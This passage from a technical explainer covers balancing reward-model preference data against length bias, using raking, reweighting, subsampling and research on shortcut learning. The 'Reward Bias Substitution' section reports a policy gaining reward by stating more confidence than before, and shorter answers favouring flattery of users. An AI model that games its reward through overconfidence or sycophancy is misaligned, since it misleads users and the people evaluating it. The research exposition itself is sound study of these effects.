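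Merging cells can also recreate the problem from the start of this section. If the longer response wins 70% of the pairs in one cell and 30% in another of the same size, the merged cell looks balanced. Merging is safer for cells in which the larger samples show similar win rates, and cells should stay separate when they differ in an attribute known to go with a change in preferences. If length preferences differ mainly between domains, the developer should merge difficulty levels before merging domains.

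### Matching totals by raking

Raking, a method from survey statistics, keeps the cells but matches only the total for each attribute. The developer first scales the weights so that each domain has the desired total, then does the same for each difficulty level. Adjusting for difficulty slightly changes the domain totals, so the developer repeats both steps until the totals stop changing.

Suppose a dataset has 600 chat pairs and 400 mathematics pairs, and that 600 of the 1,000 pairs are easy and 400 are hard. The target is a weighted count of 500 for each domain and each level of difficulty. The first step multiplies the chat weights by 0.83 and the mathematics weights by 1.25. The easy pairs now count as 542 and the hard ones as 458, so the second step multiplies their weights by 0.92 and 1.09. This leaves chat at 476 and mathematics at 524, closer to the target than the original 600 and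 400. After more rounds, the weights settle at the values below.

| Cell | Original pairs | Weighted pairs after raking | Weighted pairs with equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, easy | 500 | 397 | 250 |
| Chat, hard | 100 | 103 | 250 |
| Mathematics, easy | 100 | 103 | 250 |
| Mathematics, hard | 300 | 397 | 250 |

Raking needs only mild corrections, with weights from 0.79 to 1.32, while equalizing the cells would require a weight of 2.5 for the two smallest. If the developer discards pairs instead of reweighting them, raking keeps about 755 of the 1,000 pairs, but equalizing the cells keeps only 400.

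However, raking leaves the association between the attributes in place. After raking, 79% of the chat pairs are still easy and 79% of the mathematics pairs are still hard. The odds that a pair is easy are still 15 times as high in chat as in mathematics. This ratio doesn't change because each step scales all the pairs in one domain or at one difficulty level by the same factor.

Raking on domain and outcome separately therefore leaves the imbalance in the two domains with 700 and 300 wins unchanged. Each domain already has 1,000 pairs, and longer and shorter responses each win 1,000 pairs across the two domains, so all the weights stay at 1.

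The solution is to treat each important combination as a single attribute. In the 90-cell design, the developer can set one target for wins by longer responses and another for wins by shorter responses in each domain, which makes 12 targets. Doing the same for the length bins and difficulty levels adds 10 and 6. These 28 targets balance the labels within every domain, length bin and difficulty level, while balancing all the cells separately would require 180. Each domain target covers about 1,700 pairs on average, enough for a reasonably stable estimate.

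Some patterns can still cancel out. For example, longer responses might win too often in hard chat pairs and too rarely in easy ones, while chat is balanced overall. The developer can check for this by comparing the weighted win rates in the larger cells, and can add a combined target where they differ clearly.

Raking cannot fill gaps in the data. If the shorter response never wins in one domain, no set of weights can make it win half the time there. If it wins only a few times, those pairs need very large weights. The developer then has to collect or construct new pairs for that domain, or accept a target below half.

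## When balancing fails or costs more than it gains

Researchers tested balancing on image and text classifiers before developers used it on preference data. In those experiments, example weights lost their effect during long training, and discarding examples sometimes hurt the groups it was meant to help. Researchers have not yet repeated most of these experiments with reward models or DPO. They also disagree about whether to remove the correlations that balancing targets. Length is a difficult case because extra words can be padding or a necessary part of the answer.

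### When weights lose their effect

Reweighting makes some mistakes count more than others during training. A model that can fit every training example doesn't need to trade one mistake for another, so the weights have little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with networks trained to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data.

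The weights changed the predictions early in training, but by the end, the share of images that a network classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The first figure is slightly inflated because each weighting's prediction was a majority vote of nine networks.

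The logistic loss explains the fading. When the margin m of an example is large, its loss is close to e^(−m), so a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

Giving an example a weight of 4 has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln 4, or 1.39. This matters when margins are around 2 but hardly at all when they are around 20. Margins keep growing because a model that already classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up its scores. In a linear model, the boundary between the classes then approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples. The position of that boundary depends on where those examples are, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed the theory for deep networks.

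Discarding examples from one class did change the final predictions. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, also restored some of the example weights' effect by limiting how far the margins could grow. But the strength of the correction then depends on both the penalty and the weights, and Byrd and Lipton point out that developers have no principled way to set one to suit the other.

The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses apply the same logistic function to the reward margin, so the effect of weighting preference pairs should fade in the same way. Ordinary training may be too short for this to matter. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually train BERT for three or four passes, and the reward models of Singhal and colleagues typically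 needed only one or two. Nobody appears to have tested long training on reweighted preference pairs, so the evidence comes only from classifiers.

### Discarding and repeating examples

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared simple balancing with more complex methods on four classification benchmarks. In each benchmark's training data, an attribute is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Each combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, is a group, and the researchers measured each model's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

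The most complex method in the table, group distributionally robust optimization (gDRO), gives more weight to groups with high loss. AutoMixAlign applies a similar idea to domains. The last column lists the points of average accuracy each method lost when the researchers allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping.

| Training method | Average over four benchmarks | MultiNLI only | Loss with weak regularization |
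|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 73.5% | 67.6% | 9.4 |
| Reweighted groups | 78.4% | 69.6% | 12.0 |
| Subsampled groups | 78.8% | 68.9% | 1.5 |
| gDRO | 80.5% | 78.0% | 10.3 |

Subsampling came within two points of gDRO and was far less sensitive to long training, which agrees with Byrd and Lipton's results. gDRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, subsampling averages 82.2% and gDRO averages 81.3%.

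In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negation words often mark contradictions, but few of the examples contain one. Cutting all six groups (the three labels, with and without negation) to the size of the smallest leaves about 9,100 of 206,000 examples, or 4%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing does more harm than good here, because the negation shortcut affects only a small part of the data. Balancing preference pairs by length usually discards much less. In the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, it removed at least 11 to 26% of the pairs.

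LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the best way to balance depends on where the rare examples are. They balanced only the classes, because developers often lack group labels. Accuracy on the worst group collapsed during long training on CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments, when they repeated or upweighted examples from the smaller class. They believe the networks memorised the few rare examples that training used so often.

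Discarding examples from the larger class helped on CelebA but hurt on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds. Most land birds in the set appear on land backgrounds, but 184 appear over water. A network can learn from these 184 images that the background can be misleading, but only about 56 of them remain after the land birds are cut to the number of water birds. In CelebA, the rare blond men belong to the smaller class, so none of them are discarded.

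LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise that discards part of the larger class and then samples the smaller class more often to balance the rest. This method beat all three simpler ones on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but subsampling did better on CelebA. The same procedure would suit a preference dataset in which longer responses won 3,000 pairs and lost 1,000. The developer could discard 1,000 of the wins and give each loss a weight of 2, instead of discarding 2,000 wins or giving each loss a weight of 3.

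They also varied model size from 3.4 to 101 million parameters. Larger models generally did better on the worst group when the data was suitably balanced, but showed no improvement or got worse when the data was unbalanced or the balancing method was wrong. Reward models often have billions of parameters, and no one has yet run a comparable test of balanced preference data at several model sizes.

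### Padding and completeness

These benchmarks contain attributes that developers mostly want a model to ignore, such as the background behind a bird. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that many features in text are different, because a model needs them but cannot rely on them alone. They separate the two cases with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label changes when the feature changes.
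- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question.

A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. The word "not" often has a high probability of necessity, because removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on the other words.

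Joshi and colleagues mention text length as a possible feature but don't test it. Applying their distinction to preference pairs gives different results for different kinds of extra words.

| Extra words | If the winning answer loses them | If a losing answer gains them | What a reward model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | It still wins | It still loses | Ignore them |
| A necessary step in a set of instructions | It may lose | It wins only if the rest is good enough | Check that the step is there and correct |

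Their experiments used the same sentence-comparison task as MultiNLI. They added two exclamation marks to some examples as an irrelevant feature, and used word overlap between the two sentences as a necessary one. They balanced the labels both among examples with the feature and among those without it, then trained a model on one group and tested it on the other.

The exclamation marks made little difference to accuracy. For word overlap, a model trained on balanced examples with high overlap did poorly on examples with low overlap, even though overlap had not predicted the label during training. The two groups seem to require different knowledge. An example with high overlap may only require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while one with low overlap may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

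Joshi and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature from the network's internal representation. Balancing by subsampling lowered this measure from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks, but barely changed it for word overlap, from 3.5 to 3.6. Removing word overlap from the representation sharply reduced accuracy on the examples they tested, but removing the exclamation marks had no significant effect.

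If reward models behave the same way, balancing by length could teach them to ignore padding without stopping them from recognising completeness. It would not make them equally good at judging short and long answers, because finding an error in the tenth paragraph takes a different skill from comparing two single sentences. Developers would also need enough long pairs in which the extra text helps, and enough in which it doesn't. Forcing a score to be unrelated to length is riskier, because it resembles removing a feature that the model may need.

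*One Bias After Another* uses a test that fits this distinction. An unbiased reward model should prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. Length affected all the reward models in the study, but in different directions and by different amounts. An older model did no better than chance when both answers had their normal length, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was made verbose. The paper also reports that attempts to remove length bias can reverse it, so that concise wrong answers beat correct ones.

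Human preferences give only indirect evidence about whether length is a signal of quality. In *JudgmentBench*, the better output was almost always the longer one, but a larger gap in length did not significantly raise the better output's chance of winning (p = 0.206). If annotators simply preferred longer outputs, it should have. Still, a non-significant result doesn't prove that annotators ignored length, and a larger gap in length may also come with a larger difference in quality.

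### Whether balancing removes useful signal

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make a broader case against balancing in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They argue that too little balancing leaves shortcuts in the data and too much removes what a model should learn. Their first example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label.

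A model can still memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" means, and would then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the word pairs too would require adding each phrase with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn from the data. More generally, Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination of features, up to the length of the longest document, leaves no usable signal.

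Preference data can have the same structure. Suppose 500 prompts ask for detail, 500 ask for a brief answer, and the response that follows the request always wins.

| Request | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 500 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0 | 500 |

Suppose longer responses win half the time overall, but always win for some kinds of request and always lose for others. Balancing only the total would change nothing. Balancing each kind separately by discarding pairs would remove all of them, and the model could no longer learn to follow the request.

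Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models need defaults, because people leave much of what they mean unstated. Someone who asks who the president is, without giving a year, usually means the current one. Similarly, most users don't specify how long an answer should be, and preference data records what they tend to like. Balancing the data so that longer responses win exactly half the time would discard this information. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer models to ask for clarification or decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and they recommend training data with richer contexts.

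This is an argument against removing every correlation, and developers of preference data usually balance only a few attributes. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing reduces some shortcuts and can improve generalization, and they make an exception for social biases, where developers have good reason to remove a default. A preference for longer answers is therefore a useful default if people would still choose the longer answer after reading both carefully. If annotators chose it because they skimmed, the developer has a reason to remove the preference.

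HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, left out questions that a model could answer easily. The first models scored 47% on it, and a later one reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take such gains as evidence that larger models defeat balancing by finding subtler shortcuts, but the later models may also have had more common sense. LaBonte and colleagues show that larger models don't always rely more on shortcuts when the data is suitably balanced.

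### How reliance moves to another cue

Balancing one attribute can leave a correlated attribute unbalanced. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one response is longer and exactly one contains a list.

| Which response has the list | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 640 | 160 |
| The shorter one | 110 | 90 |

In a set of 1,000 pairs, the longer response wins 75% of the pairs, and the response with the list wins 73%. To balance the set by length, a developer randomly discards 500 of the 750 pairs that the longer response won. Length no longer predicts the winner, but the response with the list still wins 61% of the remaining 500 pairs.

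The effect on the reward model depends on what it had learned before balancing. A model that uses only the most reliable cue would switch from a length bonus of 1.10 to a list bonus of 0.43. A model that learns both cues would keep its list bonus of 0.59, but its length bonus would drop from 0.79 to −0.31. The length bonus falls below zero because lists explain some of the longer responses' wins. Of the 110 pairs in which a long plain answer beat a shorter list, balancing also leaves only about 37, much as subsampling removed most of the land birds over water.

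*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an effect in image classifiers where reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. Researchers documented it in 2023 and named it after the game Whac-a-Mole. In an earlier analysis of DPO, Moya and colleagues traced reliance on irrelevant features both to their average bias in the labels and to their correlation with features that matter. Making longer and shorter responses win equally often addresses the first source but may leave the second.

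*Reward Bias Substitution* tests a language model directly, but it penalizes length in the reward instead of balancing the data. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the 8-point penalty.

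| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both to change. The researchers' explanation is that expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the policy gains reward by sounding confident instead.

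However, the increase in stated confidence is small, and accuracy may have dropped because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact before stating it. The experiment shows that correcting length can damage other behaviour, but not that greater reliance on confidence caused all the damage.

Correcting for length could also change how much a model agrees with the user. The researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt, so favouring short answers could also favour flattery. In the GRPO experiment, though, the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy.

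Ordinary test sets may not reveal such shifts. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same correction, with identical scores on a fixed test set, can lead to a real improvement, a shift to another bias or an overcorrection after policy training, even when only the reference policy varies. Its definition of a correction includes retraining on balanced data, provided this reduces the reward model's reliance on the attribute.

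The researchers also applied a published correction, which subtracts the estimated effect of length from the score, to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all answers. But within individual prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of these had a stronger length correlation than before. When one corrected model selected answers to mathematics word problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

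There is less evidence on whether models shift their reliance to other cues after the data itself is balanced. *More is Less* comes closest to testing this. It matched the lengths of chosen and rejected responses from different models, and the attack success rate hardly changed. This suggests that other cues were enough to preserve the problem, but it doesn't show that the policy relied on them more than before. A direct test would train reward models on length-balanced and unbalanced data of equal size, then measure how much they rely on lists, confidence and agreement.

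### Attributes that nobody recorded

Developers can balance only the attributes they have identified. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods for removing length bias generally address only that bias and require researchers to identify the feature first. Averaging several reward models doesn't solve this, because the models often share systematic errors.

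No method can reliably identify shortcuts from the training data alone. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains that two causal accounts can fit the same data but imply different things about which feature will remain useful elsewhere. If every preferred answer in a dataset is both accurate and formal, a developer can't tell from the labels whether accuracy or formality matters. The developer needs outside information, such as new labels for answers that are accurate but informal.

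Some unrecorded attributes are easy to compute afterwards in any existing dataset. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text, and measures what share of a response's tokens also appear in the prompt. Attributes of the labelling process, such as whether an annotator was tired or which answer appeared on the screen first, are much harder to recover.

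Developers who can't label a whole dataset by attribute can start by labeling a small held-out sample, because Idrissi and colleagues found that attribute labels matter most when choosing between trained models. When they chose by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for models trained with group subsampling and 17.2 points for those trained with group reweighting. However, on LaBonte and colleagues' three benchmarks with unbalanced classes, choosing by worst-class accuracy, which doesn't require attribute labels, led to the same settings as choosing by worst-group accuracy.

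Preference pairs offer no such substitute. Each bird belongs to one of two species, but the labels "first response wins" and "second response wins" are interchangeable, since reversing the order of the responses swaps them. To find the pairs on which a reward model does worst, a developer needs attributes such as length or domain, or a method that discovers recurring differences, like the one Movva and colleagues used.

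### Narrower corrections

These problems have led researchers to target only the unwanted part of an attribute. For example, they can add pairs that each contain an answer and a padded copy of it, while keeping the original pairs, which still show that a complete answer beats an incomplete one. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains that if a classifier's predictions stay the same under a complete set of edits to the shortcut, they depend only on the features that matter. In practice, the edits may miss some forms of the shortcut, and an automatic check may accept an edit that changed the meaning.

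Schwartz and Stanovsky count adding examples as a form of balancing, so their objection still applies if the additions push every preference towards 50%. A developer can avoid this by correcting only the preferences that differ from people's. Results from Bharadwaj and colleagues support this approach. Their training improved the models' agreement with people on jargon and vagueness, where the two had differed most, but not on structure, where their preferences were already similar.

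This approach needs reliable human judgements. If hurried annotators choose the longer answer, matching their choices preserves their bias toward length. People who have time to read both answers, or who can check them against a known solution, provide a better standard.

Developers can also keep an attribute when the prompt asks for it. Cai and colleagues' response-conditioned training does this for length limits, which a program can check by counting words, but there is no such test for a request like "enough detail".

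*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends a test for whether a correction has moved the problem to another attribute. Developers use the corrected reward model to select answers or train a policy, starting from at least two different reference policies, and compare the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the results with those from the uncorrected model. None of the 30 published corrections in the paper's survey came with all the evidence needed to rule out a shift. Twelve came with reports of better policies but no tracking of the other attributes, and none came with measurements of the confidence of the policy's answers. Even a full comparison can detect only changes in the attributes the developer measures.
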